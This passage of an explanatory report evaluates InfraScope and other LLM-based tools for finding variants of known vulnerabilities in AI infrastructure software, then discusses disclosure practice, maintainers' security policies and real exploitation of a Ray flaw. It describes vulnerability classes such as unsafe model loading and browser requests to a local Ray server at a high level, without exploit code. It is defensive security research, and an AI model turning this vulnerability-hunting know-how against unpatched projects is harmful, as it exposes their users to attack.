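The last column adds up to 32 because the researchers attributed some of the 24 flaws to more than one reference. This is a slight problem for the definition of a variant, because if one flaw has the same trigger as two references, either the references are very similar or the matching is fairly loose.

The LLaMA-Factory row is the best evidence that a known flaw in one team's software can help find flaws in another's. It has the most attributions, and its three targets come from three different organisations, none of which developed LLaMA-Factory. The NeMo and Megatron-LM rows contain only NVIDIA projects.

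### Why it raised false alarms and missed flaws

The paper gives three causes for the seven false alarms, without saying how many fall under each:

- **Intended features.** Some software is supposed to run its user's code. A notebook in the simulator IsaacSim does so, for example, and normally only an authorised user can reach it.
- **Trusted operators.** Some suspicious files come from the person who runs the system, who could already do whatever the file might do.
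- **Overly broad sources or sinks.** InfraScope treated some libraries' ordinary query functions as injection flaws, although these functions exist so that other programs can write queries. The safe command with which LLaMA-Factory starts SGLang also belongs here.

A test attack can't resolve the first two, because the code does run and the question is whether the person who triggers it should be able to. That depends on how people deploy the software and what its maintainers promise, and the repository may not record either.

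Most of the 45 misses occurred simply because InfraScope did not look in the right place. A project may have dozens of web forms that start commands, or loading code spread across many modules, but InfraScope stopped after a fixed number of inspection rounds, and DeepSeek sometimes ended a round early. Starting from the reference also narrowed InfraScope's search, while the other tools looked more broadly for flaws of the same type.

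GPT-SoVITS accounted for more misses than any other project. When the researchers let the inspection run longer, InfraScope reported the relevant candidates in that project, at roughly three times the cost. InfraScope's recall therefore depends on the spending limit as well as its ability to find flaws. An operator who cares more about missed flaws than cost could raise the limit, although the paper doesn't report how many more false alarms this would produce across all 20 repositories.

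### Labelled findings, acknowledgements and CVEs

Dong and colleagues report 24 real flaws, which are the candidates in the main evaluation that they themselves labelled as potential vulnerabilities. They separately report 11 acknowledged cases and four that had CVEs by the time of the paper. Three of the four CVEs concern NeMo.

The counts of 11 and four also cover a separate study of the agent framework OpenClaw, so they may include cases outside the 24. At least 13 of the 24 had no acknowledgement when the paper appeared. Some maintainers may not have replied yet, and others may have disagreed. If only acknowledged cases counted as real, InfraScope's precision in the main evaluation would be at most 11/31, or 35.5%. That standard would be too strict, because maintainers who haven't replied haven't rejected the report, but the 77.4% figure depends on the researchers' own judgement.

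These findings of previously unreported flaws are still more convincing than a score on old vulnerabilities, because a language model's training data may have included the published flaws and their repairs.

### A manual correction in OpenClaw

In the OpenClaw study, the researchers looked for variants within a single project. They chose it partly because it is structured differently from the other agent projects. The reference vulnerability was in a feature that lets an agent run only approved commands. The approval check and the program that ran the command interpreted the same text differently, so an unapproved command could run.

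InfraScope found one similar problem in the same feature and another in the checks on who may use a voice channel. It then began searching irrelevant parts of the code, because its list of module roles did not suit a project like OpenClaw. After the researchers corrected one module's role by hand, InfraScope found a third flaw, in the Android app's handling of untrusted web pages.

The third flaw therefore shows what InfraScope can do with help from someone who already knows that the search has gone wrong. It is also doubtful that this flaw is a variant of the reference. The reference involved a command that two parts of the program interpreted differently, while the Android flaw let web pages reach functions they should not have been able to use. Both are authorisation failures, but that is more a broad category than a shared trigger. The finding may still be valuable, since a maintainer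 will want to fix a real flaw whether or not it is a variant.

### Whether the known case made the difference

None of the reported runs left out the reference vulnerability. Claude Code also received the type of flaw and the path from source to sink, and the researchers wrote Vulnhalla's queries for the same families of flaws. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much starting from a known case helps. InfraScope's high precision may come mostly from its verification stage, which would work just as well on candidates from an ordinary search. To find out, researchers could run InfraScope with only a general description such as "unsafe deserialisation", or run the same verifier on Claude Code's candidates.

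Other studies offer indirect evidence. In one experiment, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, gave four tools a list of the functions that each project uses to reserve and release memory. They then measured how many of 50 known memory leaks each tool found:

| Tool | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | 0% | 48% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |
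| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |

It clearly helps to know which operations matter, and a reference vulnerability provides some of that knowledge. However, the list included function names from the project being examined. A reference vulnerability from another project can direct a tool to look for unsafe loading, but it doesn't provide the name of the new project's loading function.

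Vul-RAG is closer to InfraScope. It uses a language model to summarise past vulnerabilities, recording for each what the code was supposed to do, what caused the flaw and how developers fixed it. To examine a new function, it retrieves the entries for code with a similar purpose, then uses a model to check whether the function contains the same cause of the flaw and lacks the fix. Unlike InfraScope, Vul-RAG examines one function at a time and doesn't attempt a test attack.

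*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) repeated the evaluation of Vul-RAG with models that anyone can download. The test uses 586 pairs of functions from Linux, each with one vulnerable and one patched function. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both functions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The best result was 32% in the original study, with GPT-4o, and 29% in the replication.

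Using a newer or larger model made little difference. Moving from one generation of the Qwen coding model to the next raised the score from 26% to 28%, and a model with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 30 billion. Results were best for flaws in permissions and worst for missing input checks. The researchers explain that input checks are often spread over several parts of a program, so a description of one function captures them poorly. This limitation also matters for AI infrastructure, where injection and unsafe loading tend to depend on what happens elsewhere in the program.

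*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) later compared five systems of this kind on another collection of function pairs. Vul-RAG scored highest, averaging 20% over the five models that worked with every system. This is below the score for guessing, which can happen when a model tends to give the same answer for both versions of a function.

The researchers then gave Vul-RAG knowledge taken from the test vulnerabilities. The average score rose to 51%, and the best model reached 73%. One model rose from 22% with ordinary references to 66%. A close enough reference can therefore help substantially, although the models still misjudged about half the pairs on average. Because these references described the tested flaws, they were also closer than any variant from another project could be.

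More references did not always improve the score. With one model on the Linux test, Vul-RAG scored 20% with a quarter of its original knowledge base, 26% with three quarters and 23% with all of it. Kaniewski and colleagues suggest that the extra entries may have added irrelevant or poor-quality material. InfraScope avoids this problem by working from one reference at a time, but it depends more on someone choosing the right one.

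These tests understate what an agent can do, because an agent can look up the surrounding code. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, both alone and as agents, on 879 known vulnerabilities. Agents that could follow calls between functions were better at distinguishing vulnerable code from patched code, though their reasoning was often inconsistent. The replications of Vul-RAG also used fairly small models, except for one large model that ran out of memory on some pairs.

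### Starting from a repair in Linux

A known case seems most useful when the search stays within one project. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes BugStone, which starts from a single repair. A language model turns the repair into a short rule, such as "check this function's result before using it". An ordinary analysis program then lists every place that uses the function, and the model checks whether each one breaks the rule.

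BugStone started from 135 repairs and reported 22,568 possible violations in the Linux kernel. The researchers checked 400 and confirmed 246 (61.5%). If that sample is representative, nearly 14,000 of the reports are correct. They include performance problems and other ordinary bugs, so not all of them are vulnerabilities.

BugStone's precision was 92.2% on a prepared test set, much higher than in the kernel. In real code, most uses of a function are correct, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. In one example, BugStone examined 197 uses of a function and flagged ten. Four of these broke the rule, and three were bugs like the one the original repair fixed.

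BugStone has an easier task than InfraScope because all the code it examines calls the same function. It can list every relevant call before the language model runs, so it avoids most of the coverage problems that caused InfraScope's misses. This approach should suit shared components such as pickle and Hydra, where the dangerous function has the same name in every project. It would help less with the `llama_index` connectors, which use different database libraries.

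Starting from a repair does not guarantee good results. KNighter, another tool for C and C++, uses a language model to turn past repairs into automatic checks. Li and colleagues gave it 18 repairs and tested it on 110 known flaws, and it found none of them. Most of the checks did not recognise the functions involved, and others were too specific to the original repair. With GPT-5.4, it produced 270 warnings on current projects, about 96% of them false.

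### General agents and newer models

The best results in that study came from general coding agents that did not start from a known case. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. They also ran the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects. Adding up their results for two agents and CodeQL gives these totals:

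| Tool | Known flaws found | Warnings on current projects | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 165 (62%) | 44 | 20% |
| Claude Code | 192 (72%) | 131 | 79% |
| CodeQL | 37 (14%) | 6,874 | 85% of those checked |

Agents with these models found most of the known flaws, far more than CodeQL's standard queries did. But the known flaws came from existing public collections, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed in the current projects.

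The share of false warnings is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers used Codex to judge all the warnings, including its own. They checked 621 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 94.4%, which is reassuring overall, but Codex may be more likely to repeat its own mistakes than to correct them.

A specialised tool can find fewer flaws with a newer model. IRIS, which combines a language model with CodeQL, found 43 of 105 known flaws in Java with GPT-4 but 33 with GPT-5.4. Its warnings fell from 801 to 443, so a slightly larger share were correct. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit found two of the 110 flaws in C and C++, while Codex found 66. Li and colleagues conclude that rigid procedures can prevent a tool from using a stronger model's abilities.

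Specialised tools are not necessarily cheaper than general agents either. Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project and Claude Code $9.67, while RepoAudit, using an older Claude model, cost $1,247.66 on its most expensive project. However, the general agents tended to miss flaws in very large files. File size largely didn't affect IRIS, because CodeQL does much of the searching.

Dong and colleagues expect that a newer model than DeepSeek-V3.2 would make InfraScope's descriptions more accurate and its searches more thorough. That seems plausible, since InfraScope's inspection agent can choose what to read, which gives it more freedom than RepoAudit has. A stronger model should stop early less often and might cover more code for the same money. But some searches would still go to the wrong modules because the list of roles is fixed, as happened in OpenClaw.

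The gap between InfraScope and a general agent may also have narrowed. InfraScope's main advantage over Claude Code was precision, and in the later study Codex achieved about 80% precision on current projects without a reference. The two studies covered different projects, languages and types of flaw, so their figures can't show which tool is better. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer the strongest models, so today's agents probably find more than these studies suggest. A direct test would be to run a current agent on the same 20 repositories twice, once with the reference vulnerabilities and once without.

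## Which cases count as vulnerabilities, and what happens after disclosure

Some of InfraScope's false alarms were features that run code on purpose, such as a notebook in a simulator. A maintainer who receives a report about such a feature will probably close it, and may well be right to. Cases involving model files and internal network connections are much more disputed. The program also does what its developers intended in these cases, but many users don't know what the intended behavior is.

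### What maintainers and researchers disagree about

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, describes models as programs. It equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code and recommends using a sandbox. The policy also covers the features that connect several machines. For speed, these features don't check who is connecting, and they run whatever work they receive. PyTorch's developers do not count any of this as a vulnerability.

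Ray is a framework for running other people's Python programs across many machines. Its developers write in *Security* that Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", whether that code is an experiment or malware. Anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard or job service can run code on the cluster. The developers therefore expect whoever provides the machines to isolate them, and to set up separate clusters for users who shouldn't have access to each other's work.

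There are good reasons for this position. A cluster tool has to run code to be useful. Checking every internal message takes time, and isolating the network also protects programs with undiscovered flaws. If every use of pickle counted as a vulnerability, public databases would fill with entries that maintainers could close only by removing features people rely on.

Researchers reply that users can't be expected to know all this. Siddiq and colleagues found that many developers misunderstand `trust_remote_code`. Careful operators can get it wrong too, as when PyTorch opened one of vLLM's supposedly private connections on every network interface.

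vLLM's developers now warn about this in vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators. They add that PyTorch may open such a port even when vLLM runs on a single machine. Someone with one machine has little reason to read about traffic between machines, so this is a good example of why researchers care more about defaults than about documentation.

Researchers also argue that a feature sold as safe must be safe. In practice, most maintainers seem to accept this.

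### The same loading flaw in four projects

Suppose a downloaded model file runs an attacker's code as soon as a program opens it. Whether this counts as a vulnerability depends on the project and on what the user had agreed to. The table is partly an inference from how each project has handled similar reports:

| Project | Probably not a vulnerability | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | The user turned restricted loading off | Restricted loading was on |
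| Keras | The user turned safe mode off | Safe mode was on, or Keras ignored it without warning |
| vLLM | The user agreed to run the repository's code | The user refused, or vLLM chose an unsafe way to load the weights |
| Ray | Someone with access to the cluster loaded the file | An outsider got Ray to load it |

**PyTorch**'s policy describes restricted loading as secure "to our knowledge", so a file that gets around the restriction contradicts a security claim, though a qualified one. The maintainers accepted such a flaw in 2025, and OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) records another from January 2026, with a severity score of 8.8. In the 2026 case, a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and perhaps run code even with the restriction on.

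**Keras** has a similar history. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) rates the severity of the flaw in Keras's older file format at 8.7, and its summary stresses that Keras silently ignored safe mode. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* describes a later case, in version 3.13.0, as a bypass of safe mode's "security guarantees". Both advisories treat safe mode as a protection users can rely on, although Google's security team had earlier expressed doubts about it.

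vLLM's developers refer users to PyTorch's policy for advice on models, but they have accepted reports about how vLLM itself loads them. The NVD entry for CVE-2026-27893 describes two model files in vLLM's code that always allowed a repository's code to run, even if the operator had explicitly refused. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 onward and was fixed in 0.18.0.

vLLM's *Security Policy* reserves the grade "critical" for attacks that need no privileges and no action by a user. A malicious model would probably rate "high", because somebody has to load it. The policy also gives code execution in a multi-machine setup as an example of a high-severity flaw. That didn't guarantee a repair for the pickle flaw in vLLM's old engine: OSV records that the maintainers considered the fix too invasive for code that was already off by default.

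**Ray**'s developers would probably regard the malicious file as somebody else's problem, since Ray runs whatever an authorised user gives it.

In most of these decisions, a flaw counts as a vulnerability if the program does something that the user refused or the documentation ruled out. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't help people who never made a choice. PyTorch's developers protected them by turning on restricted loading by default, which didn't require anyone to agree on what counts as a vulnerability.

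Similarly, Ray 2.52.0 added optional token authentication, which requires a secret token from anyone who connects, although Ray's developers say it doesn't replace an isolated network. Red Hat goes further in OpenShift AI 3.0, which automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster a customer creates.

### From a private report to a release

vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* describes what happens when someone privately reports a flaw in vLLM through GitHub. A small team assesses the report, works out a fix with the maintainers and drafts an advisory with the person who reported the flaw. The maintainers then release the fix, and the team publishes the advisory as soon as possible afterwards.

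By June 2026, vLLM's policy was to develop fixes for critical and high-severity flaws in a private copy of the code, and to fix everything else in public. Public fixes get more reviewers and reach users sooner. But vLLM grades severity by what an attacker could do to vLLM, and the same mistake might do much more damage in a project that uses the code differently. That project's maintainers get no warning before the fix is public.

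The vLLM team may also tell some organisations about a serious flaw a few days before the release. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced this arrangement in August 2025, when it was open only to distributors of open-source operating systems. The policy now also admits companies that use vLLM heavily, have an established security team or contribute regularly to the code. The team can remove an organisation that publishes anything early.

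This arrangement is for organisations that ship or use vLLM. A project whose developers only copied a file from vLLM, as AITER's very probably did, does not clearly qualify for the list.

Even making a private report can be difficult. The person who found the flaw in Keras's older file format first went to Google's bounty programme, which sent them to the Keras team, and then wrote to the address in Keras's security policy but got no reply. Another report from the same summer went much better. According to the timeline in *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), the security company HiddenLayer reported a different Keras loading flaw on 30 July, and the maintainers acknowledged it on 1 August and fixed it on 13 August. HiddenLayer published its account in October, which gave users some time to upgrade.

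If maintainers don't respond, a coordination centre can try to reach them and eventually publish without them. CERT/CC did this with SGLang before it could name a fixed version. Its note advised operators to keep the affected connections off untrusted networks, which they could do without a patch. Publishing before a fix helps attackers as well as operators, but if the maintainers stay silent, waiting may only leave operators unknowingly exposed for longer.

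### Several projects with the same flaw

CERT/CC's note concerned only SGLang, so the three libraries that passed model metadata to Hydra are a better example of coordination among several projects. Palo Alto Networks told all three teams in the same month and published nine months later, after each had fixed its library. If it had published as soon as the first team finished, the other two libraries would have been exposed.

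But dozens of other libraries use Hydra, and three private reports could not protect them. To warn another project privately, a researcher has to know or suspect that it has the flaw. Checking dozens of libraries takes time, and meanwhile the users of projects already known to be vulnerable remain at risk. Telling more people also makes a leak more likely.

Operators learn from a good advisory who can exploit a flaw and which feature it affects. Someone looking for variants needs much the same information, and because the code is usually public, they can find most of what the advisory leaves out in the patch. An attacker can therefore start checking similar projects on the day of publication, when the maintainers of those projects may not yet have heard of the flaw.

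This can happen within a single project too. vLLM's developers had published three advisories about server-side request forgery and related file access, and added checks to the component that fetches images and audio. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a later flaw of the same class, in which the code for one model fetched such files without those checks. Anyone who had read the first three advisories could have looked for it. If a project's own maintainers can miss another case after three advisories, the maintainers of other projects are even more likely to miss one.

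### Products that include the code

A fixed release doesn't protect customers who get the software inside another product. The vLLM flaw that overrode an operator's refusal also affected Red Hat AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI if they loaded NemotronVL or KimiK25 models. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* lists the flaw under a different identifier from NVD's, so a customer who searched for only one identifier could miss the other record.

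A company that learns of a flaw a few days before it is made public can prepare its own packages, but only if it knows what its products contain. For example, Red Hat's vLLM packages for AMD hardware include AITER, a much less prominent library, so Red Hat also has to follow AITER's advisories.

### Attacks on Ray

On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Federal agencies had three days to install the fix or stop using the software, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

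An attacker could exploit the flaw in Ray through a developer's web browser. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains that the developer only had to visit a malicious website or see a malicious advertisement while running Ray. The page could then use the browser to send requests to Ray on the same machine. Ray's check for rejecting browser requests was inadequate.

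This is awkward for the view that isolation is the operator's job. A website can reach Ray through the browser on a developer's laptop even when no port is open to the internet, so the developer might reasonably but wrongly think that outsiders can't reach it. Ray's developers accepted this as a vulnerability, which is consistent with their policy because the website's owner was never supposed to have access.

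The public records allow a rough measurement of how long it took from disclosure to known attacks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | The flaw becomes public, with a fix in version 2.52.0 |
| 28 November 2025 | CISA records a demonstration but no attacks |
| 11 March 2026 | VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, lists it as exploited |
| 17 August 2026 | CISA adds it to its catalogue |

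MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) contains CISA's assessment from November. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives the date of VulnCheck's listing, which was 105 days after disclosure. CISA listed the flaw about five months after VulnCheck did. Both dates show when an organisation recorded the attacks, and the first attack may have come much earlier. An operator who waited for CISA's listing before patching would have left the flaw open for nearly nine months after the fix was available.

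Exploit Intel also shows a score from EPSS, a system that estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS gave the Ray flaw a 0.01% chance, in the bottom 2% of all vulnerabilities. Even a good forecast will sometimes be wrong about an individual case, but EPSS probably gives low scores to flaws that need a developer to visit a website, because it was trained mostly on attacks on exposed servers.

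ShadowRay, an earlier campaign against Ray, used a different, older weakness. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found that attackers had used compromised clusters to mine cryptocurrency and had stolen credentials, source code and models. The Next Web mentions more than 230,000 servers exposed to the internet, but that is the number found by scanning, and the number of victims must be smaller.

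Ray's developers had disputed that the older weakness was a vulnerability, because they had told users to run Ray only on a controlled network. Their position was consistent with their policy, but it may have made the problem worse, since many operators act only when they can install a patched version.

For most of the flaws in model loading and inference servers, including those involving Hydra and SGLang, researchers have reported demonstrations but no attacks. The lack of reported attacks is only somewhat reassuring, because outsiders would be much less likely to notice an attack through a model file on a private training machine than a scan of the internet.

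Attackers elsewhere do follow disclosures. Bitsight's *RondoDox Botnet* describes malware similar to Mirai, which is best known for taking over routers and cameras. Its operators have used 174 different exploits and made up to 15,000 attempts in one day. They used to try everything but now choose recent vulnerabilities, and they have used some exploits before the flaws had CVEs. This is little evidence of how quickly attackers turn to AI frameworks, but it suggests that a maintainer shouldn't count on having the 105 days that passed in Ray's case.

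### More reports for the same maintainers

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and allowed them to put off lower-risk ones. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the order was partly a response to AI, which has increased the number of vulnerabilities people find and left less time to fix them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

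The order ranks flaws by whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In November 2025, the Ray flaw would have looked urgent on only the last of these, because a developer's laptop isn't publicly exposed, CISA knew of no attacks, and it judged that attackers could not automate an attack. A ranking that depends on known attacks can reflect them only after someone notices them.

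Maintainers can't put off reports in the same way, because they don't know how serious a report is until they read it. vLLM's page lists four people on its vulnerability team. A coding agent can search a project for a few dollars, but many of its warnings may be false. At 15 minutes each, BugStone's 22,568 reports about the Linux kernel would take a maintainer about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

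A tool that makes flaws easier to find therefore does not necessarily make software safer, and can make it less safe if false reports delay work on real ones. For maintainers, precision matters more than the number of flaws a tool finds, which is a good reason to test candidates before reporting them, as InfraScope does. Including a patch with the report, as CERT/CC did for SGLang, also helps, though somebody still has to review it.

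### Whether to publish ways of finding variants

Dong and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they expect their work to help mainly maintainers, users and defensive researchers who need to know whether a disclosed flaw exists elsewhere. They acknowledge that it could also help attackers find projects that haven't fixed their flaws, and that somebody could mishandle the attack code InfraScope generates.

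They tested only local copies of the software in isolated environments and did not scan or contact anyone's live systems. For flaws that are unfixed or still under discussion with maintainers, they withheld the attack code, detailed traces, logs and identifiers. They judge the remaining risk to be limited compared with the benefit to defenders.

That judgement seems right for the method itself. The reference vulnerabilities were already public, and a general coding agent with the same references found about as many real flaws as InfraScope did. An attacker willing to use the extra tokens and sort through the false alarms doesn't need the paper. Keeping quiet about a flaw also doesn't reliably keep it secret. JFrog (2025) reports that its team and another researcher, Peng Zhou, independently found and disclosed the same flaw in Keras's safe mode.

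The case for publishing the individual results is weaker. The paper names the projects where InfraScope found flaws and the reference vulnerability that led to each group of flaws. More than half of the findings in the main evaluation were still awaiting acknowledgment from maintainers. Withholding an advisory's identifier offers limited protection if readers already know the project and the type of flaw.

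Dong and colleagues could have published the list of 20 repositories, which other researchers need in order to repeat the evaluation, and waited to say which ones had flaws until the maintainers had replied or a fixed period had passed. Readers could still have judged the method from the totals.

Publication helps defenders only if they use the time it gives them. An attacker needs to find only one unfixed variant, while a maintainer has to confirm the report, write and release a patch, and wait for users and vendors to install it. Faster searching finds flaws sooner but doesn't speed up any of these steps. A researcher who publishes a search method could therefore do more good by first running it on the most similar projects and reporting the results privately, with enough evidence for a small team to check them quickly.
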